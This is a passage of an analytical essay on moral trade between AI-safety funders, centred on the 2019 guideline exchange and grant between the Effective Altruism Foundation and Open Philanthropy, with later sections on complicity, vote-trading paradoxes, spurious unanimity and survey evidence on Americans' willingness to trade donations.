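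None of these signs would identify a partner who cooperates because of Oesterheld's argument. Such a partner might keep funding B2 whatever L did, because doing so is evidence that distant strangers cooperate too, and would look like someone who was simply generous. Gloor adds that people could pretend to believe the argument so that others would cooperate with them. L should therefore give more weight to what S has given up than to S's stated reasons. If S has given up nothing after several years, L should stop under Tomasik's rule.

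## The 2019 agreement between the Effective Altruism Foundation and Open Philanthropy

L and S have real counterparts. In 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a small suffering-focused organization, and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a very large funder, each wrote guidelines asking their own side to show more consideration for the other when discussing the long-run future. Open Philanthropy also awarded EAF $1 million that July. Both sets of guidelines are now public, which makes this the best-documented bargain between the two groups, but it is unclear from the documents whether the money depended on the guidelines.

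Both organizations belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. EAF studied s-risks through its Foundational Research Institute, and in 2020 it combined this work under a new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to EAF, before 2018 people in the movement who focused on extinction had hardly worked with those who focused on s-risks, even though both groups worried about AI. EAF had spent several years trying to change this. After hearing from others in the movement, it had already shifted from public advocacy for its values towards research.

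### What EAF asked of suffering-focused authors

EAF wrote its guidelines first, in March 2019. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worry most about people who expect the future to contain more bad than good, trust their own calculations over common-sense morality and everyone else's judgment, and take ideas literally enough to act on them. Such people might turn to violence or obstruct other people's work. EAF thought taking ideas literally was central to effective altruism, and it was already arguing against placing so much trust in one's own calculations, so it decided to do less to promote the pessimistic view of the future.

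EAF encouraged authors to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without saying how bad the future could be overall. It asked authors who still wanted to discuss the underlying ethics to go beyond academic norms by including some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mentioning that many effective altruists accept those arguments. EAF also asked authors to promote cooperation and compromise, and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context.

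These requests covered blogs, social media, talks, books and scholarly publications. EAF suggested that authors circulate riskier material privately among researchers. It did not ask anyone to lie, and it asked authors to choose honesty if they could not reconcile it with cooperation.

The suggested reading included Ord's *Moral Trade*, Tomasik's articles on compromise, Christiano on integrity and Oesterheld on cooperation with distant strangers, so EAF was deliberately applying this theory. In return for its restraint, it expected regular retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to large donors and talented recruits.

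### What Beckstead asked of longtermists

Beckstead was then Open Philanthropy's program officer for effective altruism, and Vollmer and colleagues say he wrote his guidelines in response to theirs. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead asks longtermists to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives. He also asks them not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as the assumption that it is very valuable for many happy future generations to exist.

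Beckstead put one request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. It asked longtermists to mention, where appropriate, ideas for preventing astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment designed to limit the damage. The request applied only if the author felt comfortable doing this and thought it might help, the audience was open to unusual ideas, and the author followed EAF's guidelines.

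Beckstead also asked anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism to consider getting comments from someone who knew the case for s-risks. Like EAF, he put truth ahead of cooperation. He didn't want writers to overstate how plausible they found an idea, or to cite work that didn't deserve it.

Five organizations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Open Philanthropy. Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman endorsed them as individuals. EAF had also said that Beckstead hoped to encourage more cooperative writing at two Oxford research centers, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Neither is listed as an endorser, although Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute.

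### The $1 million grant

The two-year grant was worth $500,000 a year to EAF, which budgeted $994,000 for 2020. Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. Open Philanthropy said on its grant page that it shared EAF's concern for preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative work "needs to be communicated about carefully, and could be counterproductive otherwise". It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF’s work to date", although it liked some of EAF's projects without reservation.

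Open Philanthropy said that "a major purpose" of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to approach longtermism "with greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". This is very close to the purpose of the guidelines, but the grant page doesn't mention them.

At the end of 2019, EAF wrote that it expected its guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. Simon Knutsson, a philosophy PhD student who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, suggests a stronger link in *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them* (2019). He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines.

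Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, and whether anyone there had told EAF that writing them would make a grant larger or more likely. A communications officer replied that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page (Knutsson 2019, *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project*). Knutsson also put the question to EAF. Its co-director, Stefan Torges, first told him that EAF could not share more and then that it did not want to discuss the matter with him (Knutsson 2019, *Message exchange with EAF*). Knutsson summarized these replies without quoting them because neither organization had said he could publish them.

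The guidelines very probably helped EAF get the money, but this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy required them. Declining to discuss a grant wouldn't show it either, since a funder may do so for many reasons. It is also unclear how much Beckstead shaped EAF's text. EAF said it had worked with him on the guidelines, and credited him with a set of examples that clarify its stance against violence. Knutsson gathered that Beckstead was also involved in the passage about pessimism.

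### Knutsson's charge of hidden suppression

Torges sent Knutsson both documents on July 18, 2019. Knutsson quotes the accompanying message, in which Torges admitted that EAF would now do less to promote pessimism about the future and s-risks, but expected a "win-win outcome". EAF had already been able to comment on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had also invited people to EAF's research retreat that May. Knutsson was not persuaded, and on July 29 he proposed that the institute remove him from its website.

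Knutsson's main complaint was that two organizations had privately coordinated what other people should write about ethics while a large sum of money was passing between them. EAF had suggested that authors cite Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, which defends the overwhelming importance of the far future, and work by several of Beckstead's colleagues. Knutsson understood the guidelines to be binding on anyone EAF employed or funded. He was a university employee, but he says EAF told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed them.

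Knutsson also describes specific attempts to influence what people published. Torges asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted, and dropped the idea when Knutsson refused. The paper challenged moral views like those Beckstead had defended. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor who was due to give a seminar on pessimism about the future. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges told the professor, and grants that a warning about dangerous misreadings would have been fine.

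Knutsson doubts that fear of violence was the whole reason for the guidelines. He suspects that Beckstead or Open Philanthropy also wanted to spread their own moral views at the expense of rival ones. His evidence is circumstantial, and he says he is not accusing anyone at EAF of malice.

He recalls that Gloor and MacAskill had earlier privately discussed a compromise moral view for effective altruists that would count suffering perhaps two or three times as much as happiness. He doesn't know whether they agreed on anything. Such a deal would have been more troubling than the guidelines, because people would have had to present a negotiated number as their own moral judgment.

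Most people who commented on the essay in the forum thread *problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* were unsympathetic. One said it was very reasonable for an organization to discourage writing that might lead readers towards violence, and criticized Knutsson for publishing accusations without giving the accused a chance to reply. After publishing the essay, Knutsson added replies from some of the people he had criticized.

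Knutsson was right that the arrangement was hidden. Beckstead had not intended his document for publication, and readers of a suffering-focused article could not have known that its author might be following guidelines connected with a grant. "Suppression" is too strong a word for guidelines that still let authors argue for pessimistic views and prohibited only serious violence and advocating it. However, EAF did encourage authors to reconsider publishing some arguments, and such advice is harder to ignore when it comes from a possible funder.

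### Did EAF give up more?

In December 2019, EAF published its guidelines. It admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically, that some people in its network were unhappy with the result, and that it should have published the full text sooner.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum then raised a different objection. The commenter argued that longtermists gave up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, since they should already care about it, while suffering-focused authors had to present arguments against their own values.

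EAF replied that authors were asked in both documents to mention moral uncertainty and arguments that mattered to the other side. It also thought balanced writing would win more people over to suffering-focused views, and said most of the feedback it had received was positive. When the commenter asked whether authors could still argue openly against prioritizing work on extinction, EAF indicated that they could. The commenter still saw a difference between the two documents but accepted that the deal might be fair.

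The texts largely support the commenter. Beckstead makes a real concession by asking longtermists to state the value judgments behind their claims, but he doesn't ask them to present the best case for suffering-focused ethics. He recommends several articles on the subject to help longtermists follow his advice, whereas EAF gave its authors a list of opposing works to consider citing.

An unequal exchange can still benefit both sides. EAF was much smaller than Open Philanthropy, and it received money, access and a promise of more considerate writing. Its concession would seem small to someone who mainly wanted more research on s-risks, but much larger to someone who thought changing people's values was the most important work.

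### What happened afterwards

EAF planned to review the costs and benefits of the guidelines at the end of 2020 and said it might drop them if they worked badly. Jonas Vollmer, who co-wrote them, left in June 2020. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk postponed the review by a few months. According to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the Center then talked to Open Philanthropy's staff and extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. It had not given the question as much attention as it wanted, so it planned a more thorough review in 2022.

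There is no public record of that review. Neither the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* nor its review of 2025 mentions it or the guidelines. EAF ceased operations in 2025. The Center may still follow the guidelines, but it has announced no commitment to them beyond 2022.

It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy ever gave the Center on Long-Term Risk another grant. The Center's *Transparency* page lists Open Philanthropy among its institutional donors without dates or amounts, so the entry could refer only to the 2019 grant. The Center's later support came largely from other funders. In its review of 2021, the Center said it might struggle to keep operating at the same level without the funder now called Macroscopic Ventures. A year later it faced a shortfall, cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% and hoped for a grant from a large institution. Longterm Wiki's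 *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* records $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

### Was it a moral trade?

The two sides' values differed in emphasis. Both wanted to prevent suffering. Vollmer and colleagues say that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expected on empirical grounds that the long-run future would be very positive, so the main disagreement was about how much the suffering in it mattered. The exchange concerned how much space authors would give to each other's views, and perhaps the money. Rejecting violence was not part of any trade, because each side would have rejected it whatever the other did.

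Both sides expected to gain, and there are some signs that EAF did. Twenty-one researchers, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, came to its workshop in May 2019, and on average rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk gave talks at 80,000 Hours, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, among others. MIRI's director and an Open Philanthropy analyst later wrote testimonials for its fundraiser. The guidelines may have helped, but EAF had been building these relationships for years.

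The restraint also had a drawback. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported only modest growth in the community working on s-risks, and said its care in communicating about them limited how it could reach people. Longtermists' gains are harder to judge because EAF knew of no specific case of the aggression it feared, so any benefit would mostly be harm that never happened.

Factual trust, the confidence that each side would do what it promised, depended mostly on goodwill. Beckstead's recommendations often use phrases like "consider" and "where appropriate", so it would be hard to tell whether someone had broken them. Neither side published a check on how well authors followed the guidelines. Outsiders could at least compare authors' work with the texts once EAF had published them, and the planned reviews gave both sides a chance to withdraw.

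The case is weakest on counterfactual trust, the confidence that the other side would not have acted the same way without a deal.

| Contribution | Signs that the deal mattered | Signs that it would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| EAF's restraint | Torges said EAF would promote pessimism less | EAF thought many of its recommendations were worth following even without cooperation |
| Beckstead's guidelines | EAF said he wrote them in response to its own | Longtermists already had reasons to worry about very bad futures |
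| The $1 million | Open Philanthropy wanted more emphasis on shared goals, and EAF linked the grant to its guidelines | Open Philanthropy already liked some of EAF's projects |

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since said that it keeps much of its research unpublished partly because drawing attention to s-risks could itself do harm. It would therefore have reason to be careful even without payment. The extension to the end of 2022 also suggests this, since it outlasted the two-year grant, though the Center may also have hoped for another grant.

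Open Philanthropy could have been right to make the grant despite serious doubts on this point, because the money also paid for research. Suppose it valued the research at $600,000 and EAF's restraint at $1.5 million. The grant would then be worthwhile if the chance of EAF showing the same restraint without it was below about 73%. If Open Philanthropy had valued the research alone at $1 million, it would have had reason to fund it without any concession from EAF.

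The exchange of guidelines was probably a modest moral trade. Beckstead wrote his guidelines in response to EAF's, and each side gave the other's concerns more space than it otherwise would have. The grant may have been part of the same trade, or an ordinary grant to an organization that had become easier to support.

People outside the agreement had less to gain. EAF said it did not speak for all suffering-focused people, but it told them, "Your actions contribute to the extent of the reciprocation". An independent author who wrote bleakly about the future could therefore reduce what EAF got from longtermists, which gave EAF a reason to put pressure on people who had never agreed to the deal. Such authors might benefit if others took s-risks more seriously, but an author like Knutsson, who wrote about the value of the future itself, was being asked to give up much more for that benefit than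 someone who studied AI.

The commenter who thought the deal lopsided suggested having one organization study s-risks and another argue openly for suffering-focused ethics. The Center for Reducing Suffering came to fill the second role, and Baumann, who worked there, also sat on the Center on Long-Term Risk's board. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *2021 year in review and our plans for 2022*, all its money came from individual donors, so it did not have to satisfy a large foundation. It spent about £81,000 that year, roughly a seventeenth of what the Center on Long-Term Risk had budgeted.

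## Objections to bargaining over moral convictions, and how many people share them

Some of Knutsson's concerns about the 2019 agreement would arise with almost any moral trade. Someone who bargains over a moral conviction seems to put it up for sale, and people who never agreed to the bargain may have to live with the results.

### Complicity

When L had nine times as much money as S, the Nash solution required S to spend its whole budget on L's modified shelters (A2), which S considers slightly harmful. S gains a lot from this deal, but its staff might feel complicit in a project they think is wrong.

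One reply is that integrity depends on all of a person's values, not just one. In *Splitting the Difference* (1990), the philosopher Martin Benjamin argues that people can compromise without losing their integrity, because they usually also value respect for opponents who disagree in good faith. Someone who weighs all their values and still prefers the compromise is acting on what they believe.

One objection is that some deals are wrong whatever they achieve. The philosopher Avishai Margalit discussed such deals in the lectures *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006) and in a later book. He calls a compromise rotten if it helps maintain an inhuman regime, or if the other party is someone who, like Hitler, undermines morality itself, and he says nobody should ever make one. But he would not have condemned the Allies if they had accepted an SS offer to spare a million Hungarian Jews in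 return for ten thousand trucks.

Funders of AI safety are unlikely to face anything like Margalit's cases. Wendt's *The limits of compromise* (2024) is a more useful guide for them. Wendt argues that compromise has no special limits, though the ordinary rules against killing, lying and stealing still apply. Wendt accepts that integrity can be a reason to hesitate over a compromise, but denies that it prohibits one.

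On this view, S should ask whether funding A2 would be wrong even if no one had proposed a deal. If S merely thinks A2 is a bad use of money, it can weigh that loss against what it gains from L. But if S thinks funding A2 would break a moral rule, the gain usually can't justify it. Such rules forbid an act even when it would prevent several other people from breaking the same rule, although Wendt allows that high enough stakes may override them.

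A funder who sincerely objects to helping the other side's cause can still trade. Suppose L spends its 18 units on A2, and S spends its 2 units on preventing wars (C), which both value, rather than on shelters. L gets 168 and S gets −12, compared with 164 and −124 without a deal. But L gains only 4, whereas it would gain 16 under the Nash solution. Since S does slightly better than it would under that solution, L might also suspect that S's scruple is a bargaining tactic.

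Ord considers another worry, that good deeds done for the sake of a deal may have no moral worth. If Victoria gives to the poor only because Paul has stopped eating meat, perhaps she deserves no credit. Ord replies that the poor still get the money. Societies also threaten murderers with prison, and few people object that this gives people a selfish reason not to kill.

Some people care much more about not doing wrong themselves than about what others do. A vegetarian like this has less to gain from Paul changing his diet. But Ord thinks that if she avoids meat because animals suffer, she should see at least some value in other people avoiding it.

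Ord also replies to people who think morality is mainly about good character. Aristotle held that we become just by doing just things, even if we start for the wrong reasons, so Paul may grow more compassionate by eating as a compassionate person would. But this argument could also count against moral trade. If habits shape character, a person who regularly helps causes they think are wrong may eventually stop minding.

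### Harm to people outside the deal

The earlier bargain between L and S harmed W, the group that cared about wild animals and had no money. Ord expects the benefits of moral trade to outweigh such harms as long as people of all moral views take part. One reason to doubt this is that the political scientists Riker and Brams (1973) found, in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, that everybody can end up worse off when everybody trades.

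*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) sets out Riker and Brams's example in full. Three committee members, here called Iris, Joel and Kim, vote on six proposals by simple majority. The table gives the value of each proposal to each member if it passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0 to everyone.

| Proposal | Iris | Joel | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
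| 3 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −4 |

Every proposal has two supporters, so without any trading they all pass and each member gets a total of 2.

Now Joel offers Kim his vote on proposal 1 in return for Kim's vote on proposal 2. Both proposals fail. Joel and Kim each lose 2 but avoid a harm of 4, so each gains 2 overall. Iris, who wanted both proposals, loses 6.

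Iris then has good reason to make a deal of her own. She and Joel defeat proposals 3 and 4, so each of them gains 2 and Kim loses 6. Finally, Iris and Kim defeat proposals 5 and 6, so each of them gains 2 and Joel loses 6. Each member has now gained 2 twice and lost 6 once. They all end up with 0, although every trade benefited both people who made it.

Riker and Brams conclude that occasional vote trading is probably good for society, while systematic trading can be bad for everyone. A follow-up paper, *The Paradox of Vote Trading: Effects of Decision Rules and Voting Strategies on Externalities*, found that trading can also be bad for everyone when proposals need unanimous support. Giving everyone a veto may therefore not be enough to protect them if they can trade their vetoes.

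Ord's reply needs a stronger condition than wide participation. Iris, Joel and Kim all traded, but only in pairs. If all three had negotiated together, they could have agreed to return to their original votes, since each prefers 2 to 0. Casella and Macé report that when groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off.

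Such a result can still be terrible for one person. Suppose Joel and Kim make a second trade after the first and defeat proposals 3 and 6. Joel and Kim then have 5 each, and Iris has −8. She can't undo this, because she has nothing to offer that would make either of them better off.

Unlike a voter, a funder doesn't need a majority to go ahead, but funders can get into the same trouble if they agree to drop projects that a third funder values. Suppose L and S agree to cancel two conferences, one that L dislikes and one that S dislikes. An animal welfare funder that had hoped to meet AI researchers at both might lose more than either L or S gains. L and S should at least consult that funder before they sign. In a similar case, the Effective Altruism Foundation admitted that it should have consulted its own network more systematically in 2019.

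Animals, future people and any AI systems that turn out to be sentient can't join a negotiation, so they depend on one of the negotiators caring about them. Victoria's deal with Paul was good for animals because Victoria cared about them.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Two parties can also accept a deal because each has misjudged what it will do. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country with old traditions, whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbor. Some expect the bridge to bring in foreign goods and ideas that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so the bridge will make life a little easier and leave their traditions alone. Whatever happens, some of them will get the opposite of what they hoped for.

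L and S could easily do something similar. Suppose they jointly pay for a campaign for a treaty on the use of space. They agree that without the treaty there is a 50% chance that humanity will settle space. L thinks the treaty would reassure investors and raise the chance to 80%. S thinks it would create too much paperwork and lower the chance to 20%. If L values settlement at 10 and no settlement at 0, and S values them the other way round, each expects a value of 8 with the treaty and 5 without it.

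The two sides can't both be right, and no single forecast would make this deal good for both. It therefore fails the test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed, just as the bet between Early and Late does.

Mongin calls agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. He applies the term whenever people agree on what to do but disagree about why, not only when their agreement rests on a factual mistake. He uses it to criticize the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin argues that a neutral observer can't draw any conclusion from a unanimous preference when the reasons behind it conflict.

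This seems to count against all moral trade, because the parties have different values by definition, so their reasons will usually conflict even if they agree about every fact. Rebecca likes her deal with Christopher partly because it takes money away from gun control, while he likes it partly because it takes money from gun rights.

However, Mongin is asking what should persuade a policymaker who judges on everyone's behalf. He says only that people's agreement doesn't settle the matter, not that the policymaker should oppose what they want. Rebecca and Christopher are spending their own money, so they need only their own reasons. Mongin's argument is stronger against someone who says that a deal must have improved the world because both sides liked it, or who wants public money to encourage such deals.

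The narrower worry about forecasts is harder for funders to dismiss. Mongin shows that deals like the treaty are extremely common in the standard theory of rational choice. If two people assign different probabilities to events and rank two outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many gambles that both would accept for opposite reasons. Two funders who spend months looking for something they can both sign may well end up with one of these gambles.

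The two sides could avoid this problem by explaining to each other why they want the deal. In the treaty case, a short conversation would reveal it. But neither side has much incentive to start that conversation, because each believes the other is about to help it by mistake. Funders who care about their reputation for fair dealing should explain their forecasts anyway, since a partner who later discovers that they stayed silent is unlikely to sign another deal.

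### How many Americans would accept a deal

In 2024, Pelc ran two survey experiments on how Americans feel about moral trade. The first had 2,244 participants, with quotas for party, sex and age. Each imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposing side. In the scenario, a friend suggested that both of them instead give the money to a charity, which the participant had already chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Half of the participants considered donations to Democratic or Republican causes, and the other half considered donations to organizations for or against abortion rights.

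Of the people Pelc asked, 86.2% said they would agree to the deal when it involved party donations, and 73% when it involved abortion-related ones. People with stronger views were less convinced that the deal would make the world better, giving an average rating of 6.48 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 7.16 for people with weaker views.

Pelc also asked all the participants for the main reason they might think twice.

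| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion-related donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals based on political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes from these answers that practical concerns such as distrust matter more than moral ones. This is less clear for abortion, where the two moral objections together account for 29% of answers, more than distrust does. The share of people who felt they would be betraying their beliefs was also three times as high for abortion as for party donations.

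The survey's list of objections didn't include harm to outsiders, so its results can't show how many people share that objection. Some who chose "none of these" may have had it in mind, though Pelc thinks most of them liked the deal.

In the second study, Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive. He surveyed 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans in the first four days of November 2024, just before the presidential election. The money would go to public parks, a cause Pelc expected people to care less about. About 83% still agreed, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones.

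Pelc randomly described the other person as either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the opposing party. In theory, a committed opponent should be a better partner, because he gives up more by not donating. But the description made almost no difference. 82% agreed to trade with a moderate and 83% with a committed opponent. Pelc suggests that people's reluctance to deal with someone they strongly disagree with may have offset the extra gain.

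People's moral philosophy seems to affect their openness to moral trade less than one might expect. Pelc says in the introduction that people who judge actions by their consequences are significantly more open to it. The detailed results don't support this very well, because the link was weak in the first study and absent in the second.

### Taboo trade-offs

Before describing the deal in the first study, Pelc told some participants that members of Congress often trade votes to get their bills passed. He expected this to make moral trade seem more normal. Instead, it made them significantly less willing to agree to the deal.

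Pelc thinks the comparison may have reminded people of their discomfort with taboo trade-offs, a term the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues use for exchanges that set a price on something people hold sacred. In experiments published in 2000, Tetlock's team found that participants whose sacred values were threatened became even more committed to them, a response the researchers called moral cleansing.

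If Pelc is right, people who judge actions by duty or principle should have reacted most strongly to the comparison, and they did. Pelc found no effect among people who reason mainly about consequences, but the sample included few of them, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally strong reaction.

A simpler explanation is that many Americans may dislike what Congress does, and so dislike anything that sounds like it. Either way, someone proposing a moral trade would do well not to compare it to politicians swapping votes.

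The form of payment could matter too. Ord suggests that a market for moral trade might use a virtual currency that people could spend only on moral services, partly to spare them the anxiety of exchanging something sacred for something that isn't. A funder that might never accept cash to drop a campaign could be more open to dropping it in exchange for research on a problem it cares about.

### From survey answers to real deals

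Nobody in Pelc's studies had any money at stake. Agreeing to send an imaginary $100 to a children's hospital is easy, and refusing may feel a little mean. Many people drop out of real exchanges before completing them. In Coppock's vote-swapping study, for example, most of the people who went through matching didn't report completing a swap.

The imaginary deal was also unusually simple. Participants learned exactly what Taylor would have done otherwise, which removed the problem of counterfactual trust. They also didn't have to help the other side, because all the money went to a neutral charity, as it would have under Repledge. More people would probably object to complicity if a deal required pro-choice donors to pay for something pro-life groups wanted.

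The paper is an early draft that Pelc presented in January 2025, and some of its claims may change. In a later abstract for *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc says the evidence suggests that taking part in moral trade may make people more tolerant of their political opponents. In the draft, that effect was too small to be statistically significant, and Pelc warned against drawing this conclusion from it.

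AI safety funders could be more or less willing to trade than the American public. They deal with each other repeatedly and can check each other's records, which should reduce the worry that participants mentioned most. But people who have built a career around preventing extinction or s-risks are more like Pelc's strong partisans than his moderates.

Funders also have to justify their deals to staff and supporters. About one in eight participants said the deal over abortion-related donations would betray their beliefs. If the same share of a small organization's donors stopped giving for that reason, the organization could lose more than it gained from the trade.
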